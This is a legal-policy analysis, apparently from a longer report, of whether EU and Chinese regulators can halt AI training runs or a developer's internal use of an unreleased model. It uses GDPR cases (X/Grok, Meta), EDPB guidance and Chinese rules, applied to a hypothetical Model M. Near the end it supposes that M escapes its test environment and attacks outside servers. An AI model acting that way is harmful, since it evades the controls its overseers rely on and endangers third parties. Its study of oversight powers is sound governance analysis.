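The corrective measures in Article 16(3) of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance include withdrawing a product, recalling it and making it inoperable. For an assistant, that could mean a direct order to switch it off, even if only the developer's engineers use it. The sentence that sets the daily penalties is unclear, but on its most natural reading they can reach 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion a year, that is about €5.5 million a day, and the total would pass €1.2 billion after 219 days. The AI Office can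 therefore put growing financial pressure on a company to disable an assistant, but it has no equivalent power over the model inside it.

However, these powers enforce "the obligations under this Regulation", and few of those obligations apply to an ordinary coding assistant. The AI Office has to find that the company has broken a rule that applies to the system before it can order the company to comply. It could order the company to stop if the assistant also tried to detect employees' emotions at work, which the Act generally bans. But there might be no rule to enforce if the assistant only wrote training code for M's successor, however capable the underlying model was. Even for high-risk systems, such as one that ranks job applicants, the European Parliament and Council postponed the main duties until 2 December 2027.

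A small group of high-risk systems need an outside assessment before anyone markets them or puts them into service, and the amendment makes the AI Office responsible for that assessment. This gives the Office control in advance, which can extend to a company's own use of such a system. A general coding or research assistant does not need this assessment.

The AI Office's inspectors could still learn a good deal about M. They could visit the developer's EU office, ask the engineers what the assistant does and copy records about it. The amendment allows the AI Office to use this information for any purpose under the AI Act, which would seem to include supervising the model. But the amendment's preamble says the AI Office may not use one power to avoid the limits of another, so it could not inspect the assistant merely as a pretext for seeking evidence about M's training. Inspectors also have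 a right of entry only within the EU, and M's data centres are outside it.

If an inspection led to an order against the assistant, the engineers in the EU would have to stop using it. The order would not cover M's weights. Unless the breach came from M itself, the developer could build a different assistant on the same weights, and the training run for M's successor could continue.

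## EU data protection orders against AI training

A training run that the AI Act excludes can still break the GDPR, which has no equivalent exclusion for products in development. The GDPR applies whenever an organisation processes personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Processing covers almost anything done with that data, including collecting people's posts and training a model on them.

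Article 58(2) of the GDPR lets national data protection authorities limit processing temporarily or permanently, ban it, or order a company to erase personal data. They can do this even if the company has not marketed anything. These authorities sit on the European Data Protection Board, whose secretariat wrote in webinar slides that they "always have the power to intervene" in processing during a model's development (EDPB, 2025). A company that ignores an order risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.6 billion, compared with €1.2 billion under the AI Act.

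### Grok and the Irish High Court

In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) went to court over Grok, the AI tool of the social media platform X. Since 7 May, X had been training Grok on public posts by its users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The DPC applied to the High Court instead of issuing its own order. It used section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it ask the court, in urgent cases, to make a company suspend, restrict or stop processing personal data. The DPC's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) describes this as its first attempt to use the section.

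Ms Justice Reynolds accepted that the matter was urgent. She remarked that X seemed to agree that it needed better safeguards, but that it had introduced them months after the processing began and had not immediately offered them to all users.

On 8 August, X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September, X made that undertaking permanent and the court struck out the case (Data Protection Commission, 2024). The court therefore did not decide whether to make the order or whether X had broken the GDPR.

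An undertaking to a court is much stronger than a public promise, because breaking it can be contempt of court. But X's undertaking covered only European users' posts from a period of about twelve weeks, and X could keep training Grok on other data. The judge understood that X was already using the posts to train an early version of the model, but the regulator did not announce any promise by X to withdraw or retrain it.

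The regulator also had an Irish company to proceed against. X's Irish company, Twitter International Unlimited Company, gave the undertaking, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024). A developer that collects its training data from the web through a Californian parent may have no European company that a court could bind.

### Meta's pause and the Cologne ruling

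Meta planned to start training its models on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram in mid-2024, but paused the plan. According to the law firm Freshfields (2025), it then worked for months with the Irish regulator and other EU authorities, and added a right to object and technical measures to make people harder to identify. In April 2025 it announced that training would begin on 27 May, about a year late.

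Meta relied on "legitimate interest", one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for processing. A company using this ground does not need people's consent, but it must identify a specific and lawful interest and show that it needs the data and that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest.

A consumer association in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia thought Meta failed this test. It sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April and applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an interim injunction on 12 May, heise online's *Urgent decision* reports. According to a later German judgment, in a translation published by PPC Land (2025), the association asked the court to prohibit Meta from using the posts to develop AI on the basis of legitimate interest or, failing that, from merging data from the two platforms for this purpose. The second request fits the association's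 other complaint, which was under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms.

On 23 May the court rejected the application in case 15 UKl 2/25. Freshfields, which finds the judgment convincing, reports that the court considered Meta's approach lawful. However, this was a summary judgment on a private association's request. It did not involve an Article 58(2) order, so it does not establish that a regulator lacked the power to make one.

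The Hamburg data protection commissioner opened urgent proceedings shortly before training began, to stop Meta from using data about people in Germany for at least three more months, according to press reports cited by Taylor Wessing (2025). Meta had until 26 May to respond. It started training the next day, according to a later article by Taylor Wessing (2025).

Neither the X dispute nor the Meta dispute ended in an order to halt training. X gave a binding undertaking under threat of such an order. Meta paused voluntarily under regulatory scrutiny and could resume when it considered its safeguards adequate. Both cases show that a regulator can influence training without using its strongest power, but the restrictions covered only particular data and did not stop either company from training models in general.

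### Erasing a model

On the day the X case ended, the Irish regulator asked the EDPB what should happen to a model trained unlawfully on personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, leaves each authority to choose a measure that is appropriate, necessary and proportionate.

The possible measures go beyond a pause. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2024) lists fines, a temporary limit on processing, erasure of part or all of the training dataset, and erasure of the model itself. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* also lists an order to retrain the model. Individuals can also ask a company to erase data about them under Article 17 of the GDPR.

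Erasing a model would end its training, internal use and release together. The EDPB makes erasure subject to proportionality and mentions the possibility of retraining as a factor, which could count for or against erasure. A developer that can easily retrain loses less by deleting the weights, but an authority might also regard retraining without the unlawful data as a milder remedy. For Model M, retraining would take another four months on 50,000 chips, or about 144 million chip-hours, so its developer would argue strongly for a lesser measure.

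An authority may also have power over what a developer does with the finished model. Models can memorise parts of their training data, and the EDPB does not assume that the weights are anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant. The opinion then considers three situations:

- If the model retains personal data and the same company keeps using it, the authority decides case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too.
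- If another company uses such a model, the authority should consider whether that company properly checked how the developer trained it.
- If the developer has made the model anonymous and running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier breach should not affect it.

The first situation matters most for internal use. If M's weights contain personal data, using M can itself count as processing that data, even if only the developer's engineers have access. An authority could then restrict that use whether or not the developer had placed M on the market or put a system into service. But anonymisation would remove this ground for restricting M, and may leave it just as capable of breaking into computer networks.

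### A power over data

The GDPR lets authorities act when a company misuses personal data, but a dangerous model may involve no such misuse. If tests during training showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, that result alone would not give a data protection authority grounds to stop the training.

The danger a model poses could still play a small part in the legitimate interest test. When authorities weigh people's rights against the developer's interest, the EDPB allows them to consider later consequences, including risks to individuals' safety if somebody uses the model maliciously. It also suggests they check whether the developer has tried to prevent uses such as phishing, deepfakes and manipulative agents. An authority could therefore count weak safeguards against a developer that relies on legitimate interest. But the authority would be weighing effects on the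 people whose data the developer processes, so a general fear that M will speed up AI research fits the test badly. A developer could challenge an order that used privacy as a pretext.

A developer can also respond to an order by removing the posts in question, licensing other text or generating synthetic examples. The EDPB makes such alternatives part of the legal test, because processing personal data is unnecessary if a model trained without it would serve the same purpose. A ban on certain data may delay a training run or make the model worse at some tasks, but it does not cap the model's capabilities.

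Training abroad may also fall outside the GDPR. Under Article 3, the regulation covers processing in the context of the activities of a company's establishment in the EU, even if the servers are elsewhere. Otherwise, it covers a foreign company only when it processes data about people in the Union to offer them goods or services or to monitor their behaviour. A laboratory with no European office that trained only on data about Americans would not be covered. If the same laboratory had copied Europeans' posts from the web, an authority could argue that the training served a product meant for Europe, but that argument would be weaker if the laboratory planned to use the model only internally.

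### The proposed changes of 2026

The EU is negotiating a change to the rules on legitimate interest, the legal ground that Meta used. The change is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 and that is separate from the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act. Its proposed Article 88c would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The Commission also wanted to give people an unconditional right to object, according to a note by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states.

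In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, called the clause unnecessary in a joint opinion that *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* summarises. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) reports that the Council presidency reduced it to a recital in May and restored it as Article 88 bis in September. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

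Accounts of the agreed text conflict. The privacy group noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the text "digital expropriation" and claims that processing personal data in the context of AI would automatically be lawful. According to TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l'UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l'AI* (2026), however, the text specifies that developing or operating an AI system is not by itself a legitimate interest. A company would still have to explain why it needed the data, what alternatives it had considered and how the processing would affect people. If TecnoAndroid's account is correct, noyb's claim is too strong. A European Law Blog article on the draft of 2 October raises the more modest concern that lawmakers' approval of AI as a purpose could influence the rest of a test that authorities are supposed to apply case by case.

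Article 88 bis concerns when training is lawful. An authority could still ban unlawful training, but it might find it harder to show that a developer had no legal ground. Another proposed article might reduce how much data counts as personal. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that records with coded identities could be personal data for the organisation that holds the key but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. If a developer in that position bought such records, the GDPR might not apply to training on them.

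None of this is law yet. As of 24 November 2026, negotiations were waiting for the European Parliament to adopt its position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

### Model M in months 2 and 5

In month 2, M's developer is pre-training on text from the public web, which inevitably includes names, biographies and posts of people in Europe. The developer's EU office gives an authority a possible basis for jurisdiction, which is strong if engineers there prepare the data or help manage the run, and weaker if they only maintain an older product. The planned EU release would help the authority argue that the training serves a product for people in the EU.

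If the authority finds that the developer has no legal ground for training on the personal data of people in the Union and bans it from doing so, the developer could filter out that data and continue. But finding all of it in a very large body of text is difficult, and the developer might have to pause the run while it tried. The latest checkpoint was already trained on the data, and if it retains personal data, the authority might also object to further training from it. The developer could then lose up to two months of work.

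The authority would have to act quickly. Ireland's regulator went to court 93 days after X started processing the posts. The same delay would take M into month 4, with less than a month of pre-training left. X and Meta were using posts from their own platforms, and Meta had announced its starting date. A developer that quietly collects text from the web may attract no complaint until the run is over. Under Article 36 of the GDPR, it must consult the authority before processing the data if it finds a high risk to people's rights that it cannot reduce, but the developer makes that assessment itself.

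By month 5 the data has changed, and if M is learning from synthetic programming problems, with a program grading its answers, the tasks may contain no personal data. The authority could argue that M's weights still hold personal data from pre-training, so every adjustment to them is processing of personal data. The developer would reply that M is anonymous, and the outcome would depend on how easily testers could extract personal data from it.

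The authority would have a simpler case if the developer were also training M on conversations between European customers and its older model. The authority could ban the use of those conversations, and the developer could replace them with dialogues written by another model. Training on the programming exercises could continue, including any that made M better at breaking into computers.

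## China's generative AI measures and the limit to public services

China's Interim Measures also regulate training data, but only for companies that offer generative AI services to the public. A Chinese laboratory that trains a model and never opens it to outsiders has no duties under the Measures, and the authorities cannot use them to inspect or stop its work.

### The exclusion in Article 2

The first paragraph of Article 2 applies the Measures to services that use generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. The third paragraph excludes companies, universities, research institutes, industry associations and other bodies that develop or apply the technology without providing such a service. Because the Chinese text lists application (*yingyong*) separately from research and development (*yanfa*), the exclusion expressly covers a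 developer's own use of a model, however capable the model is. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU Act applies to such use.

The Chinese exclusion is also simpler than those in the EU Act. It does not require a scientific purpose, and it lasts as long as the organisation offers nothing to the public. A company could use an unreleased model for years to design its successors and remain outside the Measures, although other Chinese rules, such as those on ethics review and cybersecurity, might still apply.

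### Changes between the draft and the final text

The CAC published a stricter draft on 11 April 2023 and approved the final text on 23 May, only 42 days later. Cai Peng (2023), in a comparison for the law firm Zhong Lun, set the two texts side by side. These are the main changes that affect research, training and orders to stop:

| Subject | Draft of April 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to provide services to the public (Article 2) | Using the technology to provide services to the public, with an exclusion for development and application without such a service (Article 2) |
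| Security assessment | Providers apply to the CAC before they serve the public (Article 6) | Only for services able to shape public opinion or mobilise society, and without the word "before" (Article 17) |
| Training data | Providers guarantee that the data is true, accurate, objective and diverse (Article 7) | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities (Article 7) |
| Unlawful output | Providers filter it and prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining (Article 15) | Providers stop it, correct the problem, for example by further training, and report it, with no fixed deadline (Article 14) |
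| Heaviest sanction in the text itself | Suspension or termination of the service, with a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Article 20) | Suspension of the service (Article 21) |

The draft's scope article mentioned "developing" as well as "using". This left it unclear whether a company building a public chatbot would have had duties from its first training run, or whether its duties still depended on providing the service. The final text removed this doubt by dropping "developing" and adding the exclusion.

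The draft would have let the authorities terminate a company's use of generative AI to provide services. Neither the draft nor the final measures provided for an order against training, so weakening the sanction in 2023 did not remove a power to halt it.

Officials have given little explanation for the exclusion. A Q&A on the website of the police in Fushun, a city in north-eastern China, identifies services as the object of regulation. It quotes Xi Jinping's call at a Politburo meeting to value the development of general-purpose AI, foster innovation and guard against risks, but gives no explicit reason for excluding research. The law firm Han Kun (2023) reports that the CAC revised the draft substantially after public comments. In the Chinese version of its analysis, the firm expects the exclusion to lighten the burden on companies developing models and to reassure those that want to use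 generative AI to make their staff more efficient.

Fujio Kawashima, a law professor at Kobe University, offers a political explanation in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (2025), a Japanese discussion paper on how China balances regulation and innovation. He infers that AI companies and other ministries resisted the CAC's draft, which it had written mainly to control public opinion. About two weeks after the draft appeared, a vice-president of the tech company Baidu told a conference that the draft's accuracy requirement conflicted with how generative AI works. An engineer at a research institute under the industry ministry made a similar criticism. The Politburo meeting followed on 28 April, and six other government bodies joined the CAC in issuing the final text.

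The timing supports Kawashima's account, but the evidence is circumstantial. The objections he cites were about accuracy, so they explain the softer rules on data better than the exclusion for research. He also compares the change with China's competition policy towards large internet platforms, which was lenient before late 2020, severe in 2021 and milder again from 2022. If he is right, the exclusion reflects a balance between parts of the government, and that balance could shift again.

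### Duties that cover training

Article 7 covers pre-training and later training. It requires a provider to use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and work to improve the quality of its data. Under Article 8, a provider that labels data during research and development must write clear rules for labellers, train them and check samples of their work. Article 4 requires measures against discrimination in algorithm design, the choice of training data and the creation of the model.

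The duties in Articles 7 and 8 apply to a company preparing its first chatbot only once the chatbot launches. It is less clear how they apply to a company that already operates a public chatbot and pre-trains a new model for internal use. Article 2 excludes organisations that do not provide services to the public, but this company does. If the exclusion depends on the organisation, Article 7 covers the new training run even if the company never offers the model to the public. If it depends on the activity, Article 7 covers only the training behind the public service.

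The second reading is more convincing. Article 2 begins by applying the Measures to services, and the official answers also identify services as what the Measures regulate. Under the first reading, the Measures would cover a training run at an established company but not an identical run at a start-up. The choice of reading still affects many of the largest Chinese developers, because they already have public products. Even under the first reading, the authorities could require lawful data for the new run but would have no express power to stop it.

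The Measures can lead to more training when a provider discovers unlawful content. Article 14 requires the provider to stop generating the content and correct the problem, and lists further training as a way to correct it.

Other laws may also adopt the rules on data. A draft revision of China's general rules on internet services would require AI training data to come from lawful sources, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026). The authorities had not adopted the draft by late August 2026.

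### Inspection and suspension

Under Article 19, inspectors can require a provider to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. The provider must also give them the necessary technical help and data. The article does not mention computing power or tests for dangerous capabilities, though a request for technical help might cover both. Inspectors must keep the provider's trade secrets confidential.

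With these powers, inspectors could learn a lot about how a company trained the model behind its public chatbot. But Article 19 covers inspections of generative AI services, so it gives them no basis for examining a laboratory that doesn't offer one. Questions about an unreleased successor would also have little relevance to an inspection of the chatbot.

Under Article 20, if a foreign service reaches people in China and breaks Chinese law, the CAC must notify the relevant organisations to take "technical measures and other necessary measures". These would naturally include blocking access. Blocking access would protect the Chinese market but leave the foreign developer free to train and use its model elsewhere.

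For other breaches, Article 21 requires the authorities to first apply the penalties in existing statutes, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. If those statutes contain no penalty, the authorities can suspend "the relevant services", but unless the circumstances are serious, they must first issue a warning or public criticism and order the breach corrected by a deadline. The Chinese wording does not mention the model, its weights or its training.

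If the authorities suspend a chatbot because its developer repeatedly ignored orders to remove unlawful content, the public loses access, but the developer's engineers can keep using the model and train the next version. They may even have to train the current model further before the service can return.

An order to correct a breach could affect training more directly. If a provider had trained its public chatbot on unlawfully obtained books, it might have to remove the books and retrain the model. But as with an order under the GDPR, the provider could continue training on other data.

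### Who counts as the public

The Measures do not define "the public". They also do not mention open weights, interfaces sold only to businesses or services offered only abroad, so how they apply to these cases depends on the general wording of Articles 2, 20 and 22.

A chatbot that only a company's own staff can use falls most clearly outside the Measures, because the company uses the technology without providing a service to the public. The number of staff should not matter, since even 100,000 employees are a closed group chosen by the company. The Measures would apply if the company put the same chatbot on its website to answer customers. If employees only used it to write advertisements, the public would read its output, but the company would still not be offering the public a service that generates text. The Measures have no equivalent of the EU rule on output used in the Union.

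It is less clear whether the Measures cover a programming interface sold only to businesses. Article 22 includes supply through such an interface in providing a service, and it counts organisations as users, so a supplier is not exempt merely because its customers are companies. But the service must still reach the public, and an interface that one bank uses to search its internal documents hardly meets that test. If any business can open an account online, the CAC could argue that businesses are part of the public too.

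The argument for covering the supplier is strongest when a customer builds a public chatbot on the interface, because the public then receives the model's text through another company. The CAC seems to expect such suppliers to have filed. Under its notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), applications that directly call a filed model go through a simpler registration with the CAC's local offices. Separate rules on "deep synthesis", a Chinese legal term for generated or altered media, have a similar effect. According to Han Kun's 2026 overview of Chinese AI rules, companies providing technical support for such services must also file their algorithms if the services could affect public opinion or social mobilisation.

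Publishing a model's weights for download is the hardest case. The developer supplies a file, and other people use it to generate text on their own computers. On a literal reading, supplying the file is not a service that provides generated content. The CAC could reply that Article 22 gives interfaces only as an example, and that its definition of generative AI technology includes the model itself. It could also cite the three phone services that completed filing in September and October 2026. These generate content on the phone, so running a model on the user's device does not by itself take a product outside the Measures.

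But a phone comes with a finished assistant, whereas somebody has to build a product around bare weights, so the literal reading seems better for a developer that only publishes weights. Whoever runs the model as a service for the mainland public becomes a provider and must have obtained the model from a lawful source. A developer that runs its own public chatbot on the published model is also a provider, but suspending the chatbot would not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

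A service offered only abroad is outside the Measures, even if the company trains the model in Shanghai. Article 20 covers services provided from abroad to people in China, so it does not change this. If people in mainland China could freely open accounts, the company would be serving the public there, even if it marketed the service only abroad. The company could reasonably argue that it was not offering a service in China if only a few people there bypassed a block on access.

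In the Chinese version of Model M, the developer's engineers use M from month 6. If the company has no public service, Article 2 excludes both their use and the training. If it already runs a public chatbot, the answer may depend on what they do with M:

- Experiments on M's successor remain outside the Measures, provided that the exclusion depends on the activity.
- If the engineers use M to write training examples for the public chatbot, Article 7 covers those examples, but M itself still serves nobody outside the company.
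- If they send 1% of the public's questions to M to compare its answers with those of the older model, the public receives M's text. The Measures would then apply to M before its official launch in month 9.

An invited trial with outside users falls between the last two cases. It looks like a public service with limited places if anyone can take part by joining a waiting list, but ten paid testers under contract look like part of the development team.

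### Filing as a check before release

A general chatbot that discusses news and politics would probably need the security assessment and algorithm filing in Article 17 because it can shape public opinion, while a tool that only sharpens product photographs might not. Han Kun's August 2023 analysis calls the two procedures the core regulatory requirement for generative AI products and services.

The final text no longer expressly requires providers to complete them before serving the public, but in practice they work largely as a check before release. Kawashima cites a 2024 *Financial Times* report that models are tested before ordinary users get access, to check whether they refuse to answer questions such as what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. The CAC also requires launched applications to display the name of the model they use, with its filing number or a "launch number".

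Companies that skip the procedure risk losing their product. The first stage of China's 2025 national campaign against AI misuse targeted unfiled models, among other things, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of the country's AI governance that year. Local penalties were mainly for unsafe content and missing filings or registrations. In July 2026, the CAC announced that a later campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin (2026). That total does not show how many were unfiled.

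App stores can also block a product. Han Kun reports that on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, the operator of a leading store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. The operator told developers that their apps lacked the licences required in China.

The number of filings has grown quickly. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the national procedure, according to Kawashima. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 a year later, and the CAC reports 1,245 by 31 October 2026. New filings averaged about 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Another 955 applications built on filed models had completed local registration.

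These numbers show that the filing requirement is not a general ban on new services. They don't show how strict it is, because the CAC's notice covers completed filings and gives no figures for refusals, abandoned applications or waiting times. The notice records only one service whose filed details changed in September and October 2026, although companies update their models often. Some updates may count as new filings, but the figure suggests that first releases are checked more closely than later versions.

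Filing is formally different from licensing, which Article 23 mentions separately for cases where another law requires a licence. The difference may matter little to the developer of a public chatbot, since a company that cannot complete the filing cannot safely launch.

Filing also gives the CAC some influence over training, because the technical requirements cover training data. Kawashima describes the February 2024 requirements as, in effect, operating guidelines for the Measures. Providers must assess each data source before collecting from it and check the data again afterwards. If more than 5% of the material is unlawful or harmful, they may not use any of that source for training. Otherwise, they may use the source but must filter out the unlawful and harmful material.

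The 2024 requirements list more than 30 risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated them. These range from biased algorithms and leaks of personal information to answers about China's political system and history. The requirements also call for a security assessment of the supply chain for a model's hardware.

A later national standard goes further. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of its final version, highlights procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission. CSET doubts that authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

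If M's developer wants to launch in China in month 9, it has to choose its data with these requirements in mind from month 1. The CAC might not discover until month 8, four months after pre-training ended, that the developer had used a forbidden source. The agency could then delay the launch, and the developer might decide to retrain M. If M failed the test questions, the developer would probably give it more post-training until it refused to answer them. The developer's engineers could keep using M in the meantime.

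## Other Chinese rules that could stop research or internal use

China's research ethics rules apply to AI development even if the result is never released to the public. They let an ethics committee suspend or end a project, but the committee usually belongs to the company doing the work. The state's own powers come from a statute on science and from laws on cybersecurity, data and emergencies. None of these laws mentions training runs, so anyone relying on them to stop one would have to argue in each case that a general power to correct, suspend or close something applies.

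### Ethics review under the 2023 measures

The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued general rules on ethics review that took effect on 1 December 2023. The rules cover research on people and laboratory animals, as well as other work that may create ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development (*(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, CSET's English translation, 2025). Research on people includes scientific work that uses personal information. On a literal reading, this could cover almost any large pre-training run, though the drafters probably had medical and social studies in mind.

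A company working on AI must set up an ethics committee if its research involves "sensitive" areas of ethics, which the measures do not define. The committee needs at least seven members, including some from outside the company. A project leader applies to the committee for approval, and it generally decides within 30 days, by a two-thirds vote of the members present. It checks algorithms and models for fairness, transparency, reliability and controllability.

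Under Article 19, the committee reviews approved projects again, generally at least once a year, and may suspend or terminate them. It could stop a training run, because the measures apply to research and technology development. The company has to let the committee work independently, but it also provides the committee's staff and budget. Ending a four-month run on 50,000 chips would impose a very large loss on the company that funds the committee.

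Some projects need a second review by outside experts. The 2023 list has seven entries, and three of them concern AI or closely related systems:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithmic models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social awareness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations involving risks to safety or health.

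After the company's committee has approved such a project, the provincial authority or the relevant ministry appoints a panel of at least five experts. Two-thirds of the whole panel must approve the project, and the authority generally replies within 30 days. The company's committee then makes the final decision "based on the expert reconsideration opinion", so it could hardly approve a project that the panel had rejected, which comes close to giving the state a veto over research.

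### The AI measures are now final

In August 2025 the government published a draft of separate rules for AI, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. The government issued the final measures on 20 March 2026, and they took effect that day, according to the Chinese text. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced them on 3 April. It calls them a "guideline", but they impose duties. "Trial" in their title means that the government expects to revise them, but companies must still comply.

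China's AI ethics review rules cover AI research, technology development and "other activities" in China that may create ethical risks, according to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. Unlike the Interim Measures, they apply even if no service is offered to the public. Using Model M to design its successor would be covered as research if it created such a risk, but using M to draft office emails probably would not be covered.

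An applicant must describe the algorithms, data sources, test methods and intended products, and submit a risk assessment and an emergency plan. Reviewers ask, among other things, whether people can control the system and intervene in it. The measures do not require the applicant to state how much computing power it will use, and do not list cyberattacks, biological weapons or automated AI research as subjects for review.

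Article 17 repeats the power to suspend or terminate a project and also gives it to service centres. Ministries or provincial authorities can set up these specialised bodies to carry out reviews for other organisations, under official supervision. A developer with a competent committee would normally make that decision itself, but if M's developer had no adequate committee and relied on a service centre, the centre could stop the run.

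Geopolitechs describes the procedure as "quasi-administrative approval" and compares it to the regulation of medicines. This fits projects that need the expert panel but is too strong for the rest, which a company's own committee can approve. The committee requirement is also narrower than the article's claim that it covers every company developing AI, because the measures refer back to the 2023 rule about sensitive research.

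The AI list repeats the three categories from 2023, as China Electronics News also explains. M might fall into the category for models that can influence public opinion. That category covers developing such a model, so the CAC or a ministry could argue that a general-purpose model qualifies before anyone outside the company uses it. The developer could reply that a coding model with no audience cannot mobilise anybody. The category on safety risks would fit an autonomous agent for a power station much better than an agent that designs neural networks.

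Activities that already go through registration, filing or licensing are also exempt if that procedure checks ethics. A public chatbot may therefore avoid the expert panel, because its developer has to file it with the CAC. A model built only for internal use has no such filing, so the exemption would not apply if the model is on the list. In this respect, the rules could be stricter for internal models than for public ones.

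If M needs both reviews, its developer should apply about two months before pre-training starts, allowing 30 days for each. Follow-up reviews of listed projects generally take place at least every six months. M finishes training in month 6, so the first routine follow-up might come too late to affect the run.

A serious change in risk requires a new review and a new application to the expert panel. If tests in month 3 showed that M could break into well-defended networks, the panel could in principle reject the project before pre-training ended. But the process depends on the project leader recognising and reporting the change. Under the 2023 measures, the company's committee advises whether work should continue in the meantime.

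The authorities were still working out how to apply the AI measures in May 2026, when the industry ministry launched a pilot programme. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the programme would start in provinces and cities with national pilot zones for AI innovation.

### A statute against dangerous research

The AI measures contain no penalties of their own. Article 32 refers to other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The scientific progress law is the most relevant to research. China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021) reproduces that law's part on supervision and liability, which has applied since January 2022.

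Article 107 prohibits research and development that endangers national security, public interests or human health, or that violates scientific ethics. Article 112 directs the competent department to order anyone who does such research to correct the violation. If the offender received public research funds or made illegal gains, the department must also terminate or cancel the project.

This is binding law made by the national legislature, and it applies to research before any product exists. If M's developer had paid for the training run partly with a government research grant, and the training endangered national security, the department could end the project even if the developer had never marketed M or offered it to the public.

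It is less clear whether the department could stop research funded entirely by private investors. An unreleased model usually earns nothing, so there may be no illegal gains either, and the department would have only its power to order a correction. It could argue that forbidden research can be corrected only by stopping it. The developer would answer that Article 112 treats termination as a separate step with its own conditions, and that those conditions would have no purpose if any correction order could end the research. A temporary order to stop until the developer had secured the weights would be easier to defend than permanent cancellation.

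Article 113 covers breaches of the rules on managing research, which would include starting a project without the required ethics review. The department can order the breach to be corrected by a deadline, but it can terminate only publicly funded projects. However, a company without approval can hardly correct the breach while the work continues, so the order might pause a private training run until a committee, and possibly an expert panel, had approved it.

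Neither article defines when a model endangers the public interest. The department would have to decide whether a capability found in testing was enough, or whether it also needed evidence that somebody might misuse the model or lose control of it. Because the wording is general, the department can act on new dangers, but developers have little warning of where the limit is.

### Cybersecurity, data and emergency powers

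Several laws on networks, data and public emergencies could also affect a training run or a developer's own use of a model. The table compares them with Article 112. The entry on emergencies describes the 2024 version of the Emergency Response Law, which lawmakers amended in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

| Law | Trigger | Authority | Possible order | Could it stop a training run? |
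|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, Article 112 | Research that endangers security, public interests or health, or violates ethics | The competent department | Correct the violation; terminate the project if there are public funds or illegal gains | Yes with public funds or illegal gains; otherwise arguable |
| Cybersecurity Law, Articles 57 and 58 | A cybersecurity incident or a significant network risk | Departments of provincial governments and above, for interviews under Article 58 | Take technical and other necessary measures; attend an interview and remove the danger | Possibly, if the run causes the danger |
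| Cybersecurity Law, Article 60 | A need to protect national security or public order, or a major public security incident | The State Council, China's central government, decides or approves | Temporary limits on network communications in a particular area | Only as a side effect |
| Data Security Law, Article 45 | Serious failure to protect data | The responsible data regulators | Suspend the business concerned or close the company for rectification | Possibly, through a wider suspension |
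| Emergency Response Law | A sudden event that causes or may cause serious harm to society | The government leading the response | Restrict equipment, close premises or stop dangerous business activities | Yes, during an emergency |

The Library of Congress reports that the amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 with a new article on AI. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) shows that the article provides for support for AI research, training data and computing power, better ethical rules, and stronger monitoring of risks. The article does not expressly empower any authority to stop anything. According to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, legislators added it after some of their colleagues, local governments and members of the public asked for the law to address AI's rapid development.

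The older articles on incidents are more useful. The law covers building, operating and using networks in China, and a large training cluster is a network of computers. If M escaped its test environment in month 5 and attacked outside servers, Article 57 would require the operator to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" to remove the danger and limit the harm. Disconnecting M would be an obvious measure. An authority could also require the operator to stop training M if each new version repeated the attack.

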